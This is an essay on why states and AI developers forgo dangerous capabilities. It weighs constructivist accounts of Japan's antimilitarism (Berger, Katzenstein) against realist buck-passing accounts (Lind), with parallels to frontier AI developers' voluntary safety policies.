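# Norms or Strategic Interest: Why States and AI Developers Hold Back from Dangerous Capabilities, and When They Stop

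## What counts as restraint, as a norm and as an interest

States and companies sometimes forgo a dangerous capability that is within their reach and would give them some advantage. Scholars of international relations call this restraint, and they disagree about its causes. They have argued for decades about Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear industry, a stock of separated plutonium and rockets that can put satellites into orbit. Three of its neighbours, China, Russia and North Korea, have nuclear weapons, but Japan has never built one. The companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar decision. A developer may know how to train a model that could help someone attack a power grid, see a market for it, and still decide not to train it, or not to release it.

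Japanese leaders may hold back from building a nuclear bomb because of a norm that a country like theirs does not do so. They may instead hold back out of strategic interest, because the United States already protects them and a Japanese bomb would bring more trouble than safety. Both explanations can fit the past equally well and still lead to different predictions. If Japan holds back because of American protection, serious doubt about that protection should be enough to start a weapons programme. If it holds back because of a norm, the same doubt may have little effect, or a slow one.

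### Japan's limits and a developer's promises

Most of Japan's postwar military limits go back to Article 9 of the constitution, which took effect in 1947 under American occupation. In it, the Japanese people renounce war and the threat or use of force as means of settling international disputes. It also bars Japan from maintaining land, sea and air forces. Japan has nonetheless had armed forces since 1954, called the Self-Defense Forces, and successive governments have read Article 9 as allowing the minimum force needed for self-defence. The alliance with the United States rests on a 1951 security treaty, revised in 1960. American forces keep bases in Japan, and the United States undertakes to help defend the country, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato added three non-nuclear principles: Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them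 into its territory. The Diet, Japan's parliament, endorsed the principles in a 1971 resolution but did not make them law. Governments have since relaxed several of the limits on conventional forces, most visibly in 2014 and 2022.

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable AI models. A developer's voluntary safety policy lists the capabilities the developer considers dangerous and the safeguards it will have ready before it trains or releases a model with those capabilities. The developer keeps the right to rewrite the policy.

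### Able, tempted and declining

Restraint means declining to acquire a capability, or to use it in a particular way, when the actor is able to do so and has reason to.

An actor shows restraint only if it is able to acquire the capability, which rules out most of the world in most cases. A country with no reactors, no enrichment plant and no money to buy either isn't showing restraint by not having a bomb. But ability comes in degrees. Japan would need time to turn plutonium into a working warhead, and a second-rank AI company might match the leaders only after raising a great deal of money. A sensible test is whether the actor could acquire the capability with no more time and money than it has spent on other things it wanted.

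Temptation is much harder to establish. An actor that expects nothing from a technology will also leave it alone, which looks just like restraint from outside. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collects cases in which an actor might have expected substantial value from a technology and passed it up over "downsides that wouldn't directly affect that actor". A definition that both sides can use has to leave the motive open, but this one settles it in advance. It excludes a firm that drops a product for fear of lawsuits. It would also exclude Japan if its leaders' real reason were fear of losing American protection, which is the point in dispute.

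AI Impacts has investigated three cases, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates large benefits for each. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Countries that blocked nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year and thousands of lives. Trials that infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine might have saved between 100,000 and a million lives during the covid-19 pandemic. But these benefits go to whole societies, while particular firms and agencies make the decisions. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. For instance, it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more by selling covid vaccines two months sooner. Korzekwa cannot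 say whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion.

The same doubt applies to a longer catalogue by Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance and law. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. His candidate cases include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, the radiological "death dust" weapons of the early Cold War, and Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb. He has put the full list at about 160 cases, many of which need much more analysis, and he grades the strength of the restraint by subjective judgement.

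Some of the entries are weak examples of restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, not because they chose to forgo it. Maas attributes the early electric car's decline to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the batteries of the time stored so little energy that buyers had reason enough to prefer petrol. Nuclear-powered aircraft raised worries about risk, but they also cost too much. Maas argues that people can undercount restraint too, because they assume abandoned projects could never have worked and overlook projects that nobody documented. That is a fair point, but it does not make the weak entries any stronger. Maas finds normative concern in only "a few cases", and includes under it treaty commitments, international standing and public pressure, which a realist would count as interests. Settling whether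 a case was restraint takes evidence from the time that the people in charge expected the technology to work and wanted it, which a long list does not provide.

Abandoned AI projects call for similar caution. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations drop AI systems. Ethical concerns contributed in 81 of 91 cases from a public database of AI incidents, but came up in only 3 of 17 cases that practitioners described in a survey. Development troubles such as poor data or weak performance came up in 14 of those 17. (Organisations had dropped 12 of the 17 systems, and respondents thought they should have dropped the other five.) The survey is tiny and the database collects controversies, so neither figure shows how common ethical concerns are among abandoned projects in general. Still, a fair guess is that when an organisation quietly stops building a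 system, the system usually cost too much or did not work. Public explanations do not help much in identifying the reasons either. After critics faulted Alpaca, a Stanford language model, for spreading misinformation, the only factor Stanford's spokesperson discussed was the cost of maintaining it.

Restraint can be temporary. Maas's "indefinitely" would exclude any actor that planned from the start to hold back only for a while. Chappidi and Singh likewise excluded many systems that their owners had only suspended, such as Uber's vehicles, which the company stopped in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running in Pittsburgh. Excluding suspensions makes sense for counting abandoned systems, but not for studying how restraint ends, because a restraint that ended would never have counted. A better test is whether the actor gives something up by waiting. A company that holds a finished model for six weeks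 to complete its tests is following a schedule. If it holds the model back while a rival sells a comparable one, that is restraint for as long as it lasts. Ending it is a reversal, whether the actor openly repudiates the old rule, reinterprets it or adds exceptions.

### Not building, not releasing, not using

Japan has declined to develop nuclear weapons. It has developed capable conventional forces but has mostly declined to use them abroad. Deployment comes between development and use, and means putting a finished capability where someone can use it, as when a company releases a model to customers or a state stations missiles. Japan's non-nuclear principles also cover deployment, since their ban on introducing nuclear weapons concerns weapons that Americans built and might bring into the country.

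A refusal to build a dangerous capability is easier to believe than a promise not to use it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the hardest version of this problem, in which the United States acquires AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival and promises not to use it that way. They set aside the option of not developing such AI as a different strategy. Rivals would have good reason to doubt the promise, because any penalty the United States accepts today for breaking it may look trivial beside what it could gain once dominant. Even if its present leaders are sincere, they may change their minds once they have that power, and others will eventually succeed them. Patell and Guest think a promise could still help if rivals are unsure that such dominance is possible or that the United States would exploit it, because partial reassurance might then be enough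 to prevent a war.

It may also be impossible to give up a dangerous AI capability once it exists. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and let international inspectors check. But anyone with access to a model can copy it, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that once a company had developed a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody could verify that it had been deleted.

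### Norms, and how deep they go

A norm is a shared expectation about proper behaviour for an actor with a given identity. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, use nearly the same definition and stress the moral element, which they call "oughtness". Breaking a norm draws disapproval, while keeping it draws praise or, if everyone takes the norm for granted, no reaction at all. Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for it in what actors feel obliged to justify. For example, American officials explained why they had to go on using land mines in South Korea, which they would not have needed to do if they had recognised no norm against mines. This method separates evidence of the norm from the behaviour the norm is supposed to explain. Without that separation, the explanation is circular, as when someone infers a Japanese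 norm against nuclear weapons from the absence of Japanese nuclear weapons and then uses the norm to explain that absence.

Actors can hold the same norm more or less deeply. At the shallowest level, they comply because others would punish a breach. AI Impacts suggests that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, it would have lost its standing in the medical community and perhaps gone out of business. At a somewhat deeper level, leaders comply because they want others to think well of them, or want to think well of themselves. An actor has internalised a norm when it complies because it believes the norm is right, regardless of the penalty for breaking it. At the deepest level, the actor never considers breaking the norm.

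Finnemore and Sikkink write that norms this deeply internalized are "extremely powerful" but also "hard to discern", because nobody debates them. *International Organization*, the journal that published their article, had carried only one article on women or gender in fifty years. They think scholars had not thought to write such articles, rather than that editors had rejected them. By this standard, Article 9 is not internalized this deeply, since Japanese politicians have argued publicly about revising it since the 1950s.

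Finnemore and Sikkink describe norms as having a life cycle. A norm emerges when committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade others to adopt it. The battle of Solferino in 1859 changed the life of Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, who then helped to found what became the Red Cross and to win neutral status for medical staff and the wounded. Once a critical mass of states has adopted a norm, rarely less than a third of them, it spreads much faster. In this stage, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade, governments adopt the norm under pressure from their peers, to look legitimate, to belong and to win esteem, even where no movement at home demands it. The last stage is internalisation, which habit and professional training support. Women's suffrage followed this course. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to adopt it, and about forty-eight more did so in the next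 twenty years.

Many norms never reach the tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a theory of why it falls where it does. Their scheme also describes norms that spread among states, whereas Japan's antimilitarism, its postwar aversion to military force as a tool of policy, took hold inside one country. There are so few frontier AI developers that the one-third threshold might mean two or three companies.

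### Two logics of action

People can follow a norm through different kinds of reasoning. In *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, March and Olsen (1998) distinguish two ways of deciding. Under a logic of consequences, an actor compares its options by their likely results for its goals, aware that others are doing the same. Under a logic of appropriateness, it asks what kind of situation it is in and what someone in its position is supposed to do. A Japanese prime minister might reject the bomb because it would alarm China and anger Washington, which is reasoning from consequences, or because the country of Hiroshima does not build nuclear weapons, which is reasoning from appropriateness. March and Olsen write in *The logic of appropriateness* that people follow rules of appropriateness because they see them as "natural, rightful, expected, and legitimate".

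Most decisions contain some of each, and March and Olsen set out four views of how the logics combine:

- The clearer logic wins. Where nobody can tell what a weapon would bring but everyone knows what the country stands for, identity decides.
- One logic sets the broad limits and the other fills in the details. Scholars disagree about which does which.
- Calculation turns into rule-following over time. Actors enter an arrangement for what they get out of it, gain experience of it, and come to follow its rules as a matter of course.
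- One logic is a special case of the other. A believer in calculation can treat every rule as a device that saves the trouble of calculating, and a believer in rules can treat calculation as one more rule that certain people learn to follow.

Japan would fit the view that calculation turns into rule-following if it accepted its limits under occupation because it had no choice, and later grew attached to them. If one logic were a special case of the other, no evidence about Japan or anyone else could decide between norm and interest. March and Olsen think the two logics are distinct enough to serve as separate explanations, and the dispute makes sense only if they are right.

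### Interest and realism

Strategic interest is what an actor gains or loses in power, security or money, given what others are likely to do. Realism is the school of international relations that explains behaviour by power, threat and interest among actors with no authority above them. In March and Olsen's summary, realists see states as preoccupied with relative power and expect international institutions to reflect the interests of the strongest. Realists can also explain why a state forgoes a weapon, since acquiring it may provoke the neighbours or duplicate what an ally already supplies. Many of them read Japan's military restraint as buck-passing, which means leaving a costly task such as defence to an ally who will do it anyway. Constructivists, the rival school, explain behaviour by shared norms and identities, which they think also shape what a state wants in the first place. Two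 constructivists, Thomas Berger and Peter Katzenstein, trace Japan's restraint to antimilitarism.

"Interest" has to be defined narrowly, or it will cover every motive. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that a rational choice theorist can include altruism or religion in an actor's preferences as easily as money, and that following a norm is often self-interested. Suppose an AI company turns down military work because its engineers would otherwise resign. The engineers are following a norm, but the company, as far as anyone can tell, is acting out of interest because it needs to keep its staff. Limiting interest to power, security and money leaves duty and conscience as separate motives, which evidence can then count for or against. Reputation can fall into either category. A good name is an interest when it is wanted for the customers it brings in, but not when a founder wants it for its own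 sake, and a single press release can serve both purposes.

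## The constructivist account: a single antimilitarist norm

By the 1970s Japan was the second-largest economy in the world and could have paid for armed forces to match. It did not build them, and Thomas Berger and Peter Katzenstein trace the reason to norms that took hold inside Japan after 1945. Berger set out his case in *From sword to chrysanthemum*, an article of 1993, and then in *Cultures of Antimilitarism* (1998), a book that adds Germany as a second case. Katzenstein's fullest statement is *Cultural Norms and National Security* (1996), which followed joint work with Nobuo Okawara. They disagree in places, but they share an argument:

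1. Defeat in 1945 discredited the armed forces, which most Japanese blamed for a reckless and ruinous war.
2. Politicians fought until about 1960 over what the country should learn from this. The winning answer was that Japan should trade, arm lightly and rely on the United States.
3. The winners fixed their answer in laws, bargains between parties and budget rules, which later politicians found hard to undo.
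4. Leaders and voters who grew up with these arrangements came to see Japan's interests as mainly economic and diplomatic.
5. Military policy therefore stayed restrained while Japan's power relative to other states rose.

In his 1996 chapter *Norms, Identity, and National Security in Germany and Japan*, Berger concedes to the realists that an occupied and bankrupt Japan had little choice but to join the American side. Miyashita (2006) points out in *Where do norms come from?* that Berger also grants in his book that without American protection, Japan would probably have had to build much stronger forces, including nuclear weapons. Berger argues that this protection allowed Japan to be restrained but did not require as much restraint as Japan showed, and that the difference became clear once Japan had recovered and had real choices.

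### From the memory of war to a cabinet decision

About three million Japanese died in the war. Berger does not think such losses are enough to turn a country against its army, since Germany lost a terrible war in 1918 and later turned to Hitler. But defeat made attitudes unusually easy to change for a few years, and two groups took advantage. The American occupiers put wartime leaders on trial, cut militarist passages from schoolbooks and ran antimilitary propaganda nearly as fierce as the wartime propaganda had been. Japanese politicians had their own grudges against the army. Unions and socialists were its old enemies, and conservatives such as Shigeru Yoshida, the dominant prime minister of the period, blamed it for wrecking party government in the 1930s.

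The Korean War then led Washington to demand that Japan rearm. The left wanted unarmed neutrality, the far right wanted unrestricted rearmament, and neither position could win an election. Yoshida's centrists got their alliance and their army by promising that the army would stay small and at home. They justified the bargain by describing Japan as a "merchant nation", which combined the left's ideal of a "peace nation" with making money. The bargain's makers knew it was makeshift, and many hoped to undo it. Their successors took for granted both the bargain and the reasons Yoshida's side had given for it.

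Institutions helped to keep the bargain in place. Revising Article 9 requires a two-thirds vote in the Diet, and the ruling Liberal Democratic Party never held that many seats. *Japan's Security Policy* (Katzenstein and Okawara 1990) describes how the Defense Agency, which ran the armed forces, had little independence. Other ministries always filled at least four of its eleven top civilian posts, usually with people who had never worked at the agency. A trade ministry official ran the equipment bureau, and someone from the Finance Ministry almost always ran the finance bureau. The military chiefs did not brief the prime minister. In 1978 the government dismissed its top officer, Hiroomi Kurisu, after he told a press conference that the forces might have to act outside the law in an emergency. Anyone proposing a larger military role had to persuade officials who had learned in their careers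 to think about budgets, exports and relations with Washington.

An episode from 1987 shows how the antimilitarist norm could decide a question in cabinet. The United States asked for military help in protecting Kuwaiti tankers in the Persian Gulf, and Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone and the Foreign Ministry at first favoured sending some. Opponents objected that Japanese ships might end up fighting, although Japan's rule was to use force only if attacked directly, and that their presence would upset Japan's policy of staying on good terms with every state in the region. The chief cabinet secretary, Masaharu Gotoda, refused to sign the cabinet decision. To proceed, Nakasone would have had to dismiss Gotoda and suffer serious political damage, and the plan went no further.

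Katzenstein and Okawara take this story from Gotoda's own memoirs, which unsurprisingly present him in a good light. Japan also had reasons to refuse apart from the norm. It needed good relations in the Gulf to secure oil, and the Americans had made it clear that they would accept a non-military contribution, so it had little to lose by refusing. However, Berger reports that many Japanese foreign policy experts thought that sending at least minesweepers would serve the country's interests.

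The weakest part of the argument is the claim that these arrangements changed what leaders wanted. By Berger's account, Prime Ministers Nobusuke Kishi and Eisaku Sato would gladly have built up the military but held back because of pressure at home. They treated antimilitarism as a constraint imposed by other people's views, which is the shallowest way of following a norm. Berger has better evidence from the 1980s, when nationalists such as Shintaro Ishihara gave up trying to rally support around defence and turned to trade disputes instead, which suggests that even the right had come to think of Japan's strength as commercial.

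### Lessons and contests

Berger bases his explanation on what people learned from the war. He writes that Japan and Germany share "an iron determination to avoid a repetition of past ..." (quoted in Miyashita). In his view, political struggle mattered mainly in the founding years. After about 1960, he argues, the lesson was part of the country's identity and changed slowly, as core convictions usually do.

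Katzenstein thinks norms are always "contested and made and remade through politics". He also distinguishes legal norms, chiefly Article 9, from the social norms reflected in public opinion. He and Okawara give more weight to public opinion, because governments have repeatedly reinterpreted the constitution to suit what the public would accept. During the 1980s, governments stretched "self-defence" to cover convoying American ships and patrolling sea lanes up to a thousand miles out, without changing a word of Article 9. Katzenstein and Okawara conclude that Japan's norms are firmly anchored yet remarkably open to gradual change. A large reinterpretation that met little public opposition would therefore be strong evidence against Berger's account but only weak evidence against Katzenstein's.

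### Power, polls and the German comparison

Both men start from the contrast between Japan's rising rank and its steady policy. Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist theorist of the time, expected in 1993 that Japan would soon have nuclear weapons. Instead, Berger notes, growth in the defence budget fell to 0.7%, the lowest in more than thirty years. This slowdown is weak evidence for a norm, because the Soviet threat had just disappeared and any state that arms only against threats would have slowed its spending too. How restrained Japan looks also depends on the measure. Jennifer Lind, who looks at total spending rather than spending as a share of the economy, counts Japan among the world's foremost military powers.

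The late 1960s are a harder test of this account. China had the bomb, and the Soviet Union could now hit American cities, which made it less certain that the United States would risk a nuclear war for Tokyo. Sato's government privately studied whether Japan should have nuclear weapons and decided against them. Berger grants that fear of a regional arms race contributed to the decision, but thinks the political damage at home was decisive. A realist could accept all of his facts and still conclude that the fear of an arms race mattered more.

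Berger's best case is the Gulf War of 1990–91. Japanese leaders and security experts, he writes, believed that Japan had to take part, because heavy American losses in a war that rich allies had sat out might turn the American public against defending those allies. A shrewd free rider would have sent a token force, as Italy and Belgium did, so that it could keep free-riding. Japan sent no troops because the public would not accept it, so domestic antimilitarism prevailed over the leaders' own view of the national interest. The sourcing is weak, however, because Berger's evidence for what Japanese leaders believed is his conversations with two well-connected Japanese.

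*Reluctant Warriors*, a 2019 book that Berger co-wrote with Sakaki, Maull and others, reports that Japan sent 650 troops to Iraq on a tightly limited humanitarian mission, while South Korea sent 3,600. South Korea also depends on American protection and has a more dangerous neighbour across its border, so dependence alone can't explain why Japan sent so few.

The opinion polls are weaker evidence than their place in the argument suggests. Berger cites a rise in support for alignment with the United States from 44% in 1960 to 49% in 1978, while support for neutrality fell from 32% to 25%. Those are small shifts over eighteen years, and support for an alliance with the world's strongest military power is a questionable sign of antimilitarism. A 1972 survey by the newspaper *Yomiuri* fits the thesis better. Only 6% of respondents thought military power a very effective way to defend the country,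 against 32% for economic means such as aid and trade.

Constructivists use the German case to show that Japan's restraint is not just a cultural oddity. The Allies defeated, occupied and disarmed both countries, both grew rich again, and both avoided using force abroad. But both also had American protection, so the norm, the alliance or both could explain their restraint. Berger himself attributes much of the contrast between them to geography. West Germany had the Soviet army on its border and feared that the Americans would leave, so it tied itself into NATO as tightly as it could. Japan, an island, was more afraid of entrapment, or being drawn by an ally into a war it did not want, such as Korea or Vietnam, so it kept some distance.

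The two countries' treatment of their own soldiers is more revealing. Both were new democracies with a bad military past, and they chose opposite ways to control their armies. Germans remembered a small professional force, well to the right of the rest of society, that had helped Hitler into office. They introduced conscription and trained recruits in democratic values so that the army would resemble the country. The Japanese remembered a mass army with deep roots in society, so they isolated its successor under civilian bureaucrats, and conscription never reached the political agenda. German parties went on defending conscription after the Soviet threat had gone, which suggests that military need was not their only reason for it. Berger therefore has good grounds for saying that what each country remembered shaped its policy. The comparison is much less informative about how large an army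 either country would want or where it would send it.

Italy is a third case that is hard for every account to explain. It too lost the war and relied on the Americans, yet it sent forces to the Gulf. So neither defeat nor American protection is enough to produce restraint like Japan's, and much depends on how politicians interpreted the defeat afterwards.

### How such a restraint should end

If the argument is right, we would expect a reversal to be slow in most cases. Berger calls the pace of change "glacial", and notes that Japan's ruling party took more than five years after the Vietnam War to agree on closer military ties with the United States. We would also expect leaders to present each step as faithful to the old principles. When the government dropped its cap on defence spending at 1% of national income in 1986, it introduced five-year budgets to control the growth. Finally, we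 would expect people at home to resist, even when the threat is real. When Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda tried to pass laws for a military emergency in 1978, strong opposition forced him to water down or abandon them.

Berger expects rapid change only after a shock that persuades leaders their whole approach has failed. For Japan, his examples are the collapse of the American alliance together with a major new threat, or an attack on a Japanese city that American deterrence had failed to prevent. Even then, he expects a fierce argument over what the event meant, whose outcome nobody could predict from outside pressures alone.

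A realist would also expect Japan to rearm if it lost its protector and gained an enemy, so that scenario does not distinguish the two accounts. Their predictions differ when the threat grows but the alliance holds, which is roughly the situation in which Japan relaxed its limits in 2014 and 2022. In that case, a realist expects policy to keep pace with the threat, while a constructivist expects it to lag behind, with a fight at each step.

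Berger also says he would count the link between culture and policy as refuted if a government made major changes that violated the norm and no demonstrations, political confrontations or changes of government followed. Few writers on culture commit themselves to a test like this. But he can always say that a change that met no resistance was not a major one.

Germany soon changed faster than Berger had predicted, without first suffering the kind of shock he had described. In 1994 its constitutional court allowed combat missions beyond NATO's area if parliament approved and other countries took part. Five years later German aircraft joined NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The manner of the change fits Berger's account better than its speed does, because German politicians justified the use of force in moral terms. Sakaki and colleagues find that German debates moved from legality to morality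 after the ruling, whereas the Japanese still argue about whether a mission is constitutional.

### A uniform and fixed culture?

In *Constructivism and Japan's Identity and Foreign Policy*, Alexander Bukh argues that Berger and Katzenstein reduce a varied society to a single attitude. To make the cause fit the effect, he says, they treat both culture and policy as more stable than they were and sort everything into militarist or pacifist. In his view, the exaggeration begins with their account of prewar Japan. Berger says Japanese had no word for "civilian" before 1945 and treats this as a sign of how militarist the country was. Bukh replies that several everyday words existed, and that officials coined a new one in 1946 only because the constitution needed a legal term.

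His rereading of the polls does more damage. Katzenstein and Okawara cite a finding that fewer than one in five Japanese would use force to resist an invasion. In the surveys that Bukh collects, 42% said in 1969 that they would support violent resistance, and only 6.5% would not resist at all. The gap probably comes from the difference between fighting oneself and backing those who fight. Either way, this was not a nation of pacifists: only 17% favoured unarmed neutrality in 1967, and approval of the armed forces rose through the Cold War. (When about 40% give no clear answer on how willing they are to defend Japan, Bukh puts it down to Japanese modesty, and admits that this comes close to the stereotyping he objects to.)

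Bukh attributes Japan's apparent antimilitarism to nationalism and indifference. Protesters in 1960 chanted "Never again war on our land!", which expresses a wish to keep war away from Japan rather than a rejection of all war. Yasuhiro Izumikawa has since divided the norm into separate motives along similar lines. Bukh thinks the public did not care about the Gulf War because it was distant. That may be true, but it does not explain why leaders who wanted to send forces felt unable to overrule the public, since indifferent voters do not usually punish a government for a token deployment.

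Two of Bukh's other points are harder to answer. The first is that Japan never faced a threat during the Cold War that forced it to consider fighting, so its record fits realism and constructivism equally well. The second is that Berger never defines how large a shift would count as real change, and Bukh suspects that only invading a neighbour would qualify.

Berger and his later co-authors have accepted part of this criticism. Sakaki and colleagues describe a culture as a set of overlapping ideas that leaders reinterpret as circumstances change, sometimes deliberately, to make a policy they already want look legitimate. They give the alliance with the United States equal weight in explaining policy. They still find a lot of continuity. In a 2015 poll, 23% of Japanese wanted a more active military role in the region and 68% wanted to limit it. This version explains change better but predicts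 less. If skilled politicians can fit the norm to the policy they prefer, antimilitarism may affect the speed and wording of a reversal more than whether it happens.

### Finding a norm after the fact

Critics of constructivism object that one can find an earlier idea resembling any policy. Many ideas circulated in postwar Japan, including unarmed neutrality, economic nationalism and an independent nuclear-armed defence on the French model. Had Japan built nuclear weapons, someone could have attributed the decision to its samurai tradition. Berger leaves himself open to this objection when he admits that nothing in the idea of a merchant nation forbids sending troops abroad.

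Like Finnemore and Sikkink, he looks for evidence of the norm outside the behaviour it is meant to explain, in polls, parliamentary debates and editorials. He then checks whether beliefs and policy move together over decades. This avoids the circularity, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that a third factor, such as American protection, drives both. Katzenstein instead traces the political fight in which one idea beat the others. Miyashita objects that Katzenstein's explanation of why the doves won brings power and interest back in, and uses shifts in existing opinion polls to argue that the norm depended on power and interest.

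In *The Culture of National Security*, the 1996 volume he edited, Katzenstein writes that states undoubtedly seek material power, and claims only that culture helps to define what they want it for. In Katzenstein and Okawara (2001), he no longer defends any single school. They argue that realism cannot predict whether Japan will side with the United States against China or with China against the United States. Theories of efficient cooperation cannot explain why the two allies' 1997 defence guidelines were deliberately vague about where Japan would help, covering "situations in areas surrounding Japan". (A Foreign Ministry official who tied the phrase to the Far East in 1998 soon lost his post.) Constructivism on its own is also inadequate, because shared identities take decades to form, and Asia's regional security forum met for one day a year and avoided Korea, Taiwan and the South China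 Sea.

Their remedy is to combine power, interest and norms case by case. This is a sensible way to write about Japan, and it probably describes how Japanese cabinets decide. But it makes the complaint about after-the-fact explanation harder to answer, because an analyst with three kinds of cause available will nearly always find one that fits. To predict a reversal, the analyst has to say beforehand which cause will outweigh the others when they conflict.

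## The realist account: restraint as calculation

Realists predict that interests will win when they conflict with norms. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, applied this view to Japan in *Pacifism or Passing the Buck?* (2004), an article written against Berger and Katzenstein. Lind argues that Japan became a major military power after the war, judging by its spending and purchases. It did little where the United States would do the work, and more when threats grew or the American commitment looked doubtful. She concludes that buck-passing explains this record better than pacifism, because a pacifist country would not have built such forces or expanded them at those moments.

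### Weak by which measure?

Japan usually spent about 1% of its national income on defence, while other great powers spent between 1.5% and 3%. Lind thinks this comparison is misleading, because a large economy can pay for a large military with a small share of its income. She writes that Japan had gone "from a burned-out ruin to one of the world's foremost military powers". It ranked second in the world in total spending at market exchange rates, and third, behind the United States and Russia, after adjustment for price differences between countries.

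Most of Japan's strength was at sea and in the air. *Strategies vs. Norms* (Green 2011), an essay that sides with Lind, describes the largest destroyer force in the Pacific, a hundred anti-submarine patrol aircraft, and more minesweepers than the United States had. Japan had no marine corps, no cruise missiles and little means of carrying an army overseas. The design of these forces does not favour either account, because it suits both a country that guards its own waters and leaves attacking to its ally and a country that takes Article 9 seriously.

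Miyashita accepts that Japan was not weak, but replies that it spent far less on defense than one would expect of an economy that size. The size of the budget also somewhat overstates Japan's military strength. *The Schizophrenic Superpower*, in The National Interest, put the budget at $41 billion, the third largest in the world, with more than half going to salaries and other personnel costs.

Total spending indicates the military strength China would face in a war with Japan. The share of income spent on defence is closer to what restraint means, because it shows how much the Japanese were willing to give up. Lind herself uses the share this way in *Japan's Security Evolution* (2016), where she calls Japan the most dovish of the great powers and cites its 1% against a world average of 2.3%. Her ranking by total spending refutes the claim that Japan disarmed, but it doesn't explain why a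 country that could have afforded to spend twice as much chose not to. Antimilitarists and buck-passers would both choose a low share.

### When Japan did more

The timing of Japan's military growth is more useful evidence. When the balance of power turns against it, a buck-passer first waits for its ally to restore the balance, and does more itself only if the ally fails. This strategy suits islands, which are hard to invade, and countries with a strong protector. Realists also describe states that try to dominate their region, join an aggressor for a share of the spoils, or confront a threat directly. Green finds that none of these alternatives fits postwar Japan.

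Until the mid-1970s the Soviet Union kept most of its forces in Europe, while China and North Korea had mainly land armies. Japan did little to build up its military and avoided sending troops to Korea or Vietnam. The Soviet navy then expanded in the Pacific just as the Americans were cutting back. By 1982 the Soviet Pacific Fleet displaced 1.6 million tons and the American Seventh Fleet 600,000. The United States had left Vietnam, President Carter had planned to withdraw troops from South Korea, and after 1979 the United States increasingly needed its forces in the Persian Gulf.

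Japan's Defense Agency concluded in 1977 that the Americans could no longer provide as much for their allies as before. From 1978 Japan bought F-15 fighters and radar planes, followed by patrol aircraft, new submarines and four destroyers with the advanced Aegis radar. It also began joint planning with American forces. The left protested that some of this was illegal, but the ruling party went ahead.

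This fits buck-passing well, but the list of purchases overstates how much policy changed. Air University's *Japan's Self-Imposed One Percent* shows that even in 1988 and 1989 Japan spent only 1.013% and 1.006% of national income on defence. A government that always spent 1% of a fast-growing economy would have bought more aircraft every year, with or without a Soviet fleet nearby. Japan's deployments are more convincing evidence, because a fixed budget rule cannot explain why it moved most of its ground troops to Hokkaido, the northern island closest to the Soviet build-up.

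The result is less clear for the years after the Soviet collapse. Between 1976 and 1995, Green reports, Japan cut its tanks by a quarter and its regional ground units by a third, as a realist would expect of a country that had lost its main enemy. But it also planned two more Aegis destroyers and bought tanker aircraft and large transport ships. North Korea's 1998 missile launch over Japan explains some of the new equipment, but hardly all of it. Lind's verdict on buck-passing in this period was "neither a strong 'pass' nor a strong 'fail'".

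### China and the end of buck-passing

In 2015 Japan passed laws that let its forces fight alongside an ally under attack if Japan's own survival is at stake. Lind saw the old pattern continuing, while newspapers announced the end of Japanese pacifism. She summed up the pattern in her 2016 paper as "Japan does less when it can; more when it must." China was modernising its navy and pressing its claim to islands that Japan controls, and many Japanese doubted that the United States would risk a war over them. One member of a government advisory panel warned that the Americans would leave Japan to defend its outlying islands alone if it was not ready to fight beside them.

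But China had been growing stronger for a long time before Japan spent much more on defence. In 2018–19 China spent $175 billion on its military and Japan $47 billion, according to The American Interest's *Japan Confronts a Nuclear Future* (2019). An article from AIER, a free-market research institute, reports that Lind herself, writing with the strategist Elbridge Colby, later complained that Japan's defence effort had "barely budged" in response. A buck-passer could behave this way as long as the Americans kept the balance favourable. But in that case the threat from China cannot by itself explain the 2015 laws, and doubts about the United States must explain most of the change. Sherrill and Hough tested several theories on Japan's policy towards China and found only limited support for constructivism and for structural realism, the version of realism associated with Kenneth Waltz.

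In 2016 Lind thought the Japanese public unlikely to support higher defence spending. In 2022 the government decided to raise it to 2% of national income by 2027, and in 2023 Lind changed her view in a short notice, *The End of Japanese Buck-Passing*, which argued that Japan had become America's most important ally. Realism can explain the change of strategy, since buck-passing is only one of the strategies realists allow, and a state should drop it when it stops working. But the change counts against the claim that 2015 was mere continuity, unless something changed sharply in the next seven years. It is also uncertain whether Japan has stopped passing the buck. Kavanagh (2023) warned in *Japan's New Defense Budget Is Still Not Enough* that the build-up might be too slow to lighten the American burden in the region.

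### Did Lind attack the right theory?

Muninn's blog post *Testing Theories of Japanese Security Policy* (2004) relays an early constructivist objection to Lind. Sayaka, a fellow blogger, argued that Lind had attacked a straw man, because constructivists do not look only at ideas. She also argued that the size of Japan's forces is the wrong test, since the puzzle is why Japan acquired so much military power and then did not use it as other countries do.

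This is largely right about Berger and Katzenstein. Both knew that Japan had substantial armed forces, and Berger's account of the merchant nation includes the bargain that created them. But Lind does discuss the use of force. She attributes Japan's absence from the wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf to fear of entrapment, and its first peacekeeping law to foreign criticism after the Gulf War that it was free-riding.

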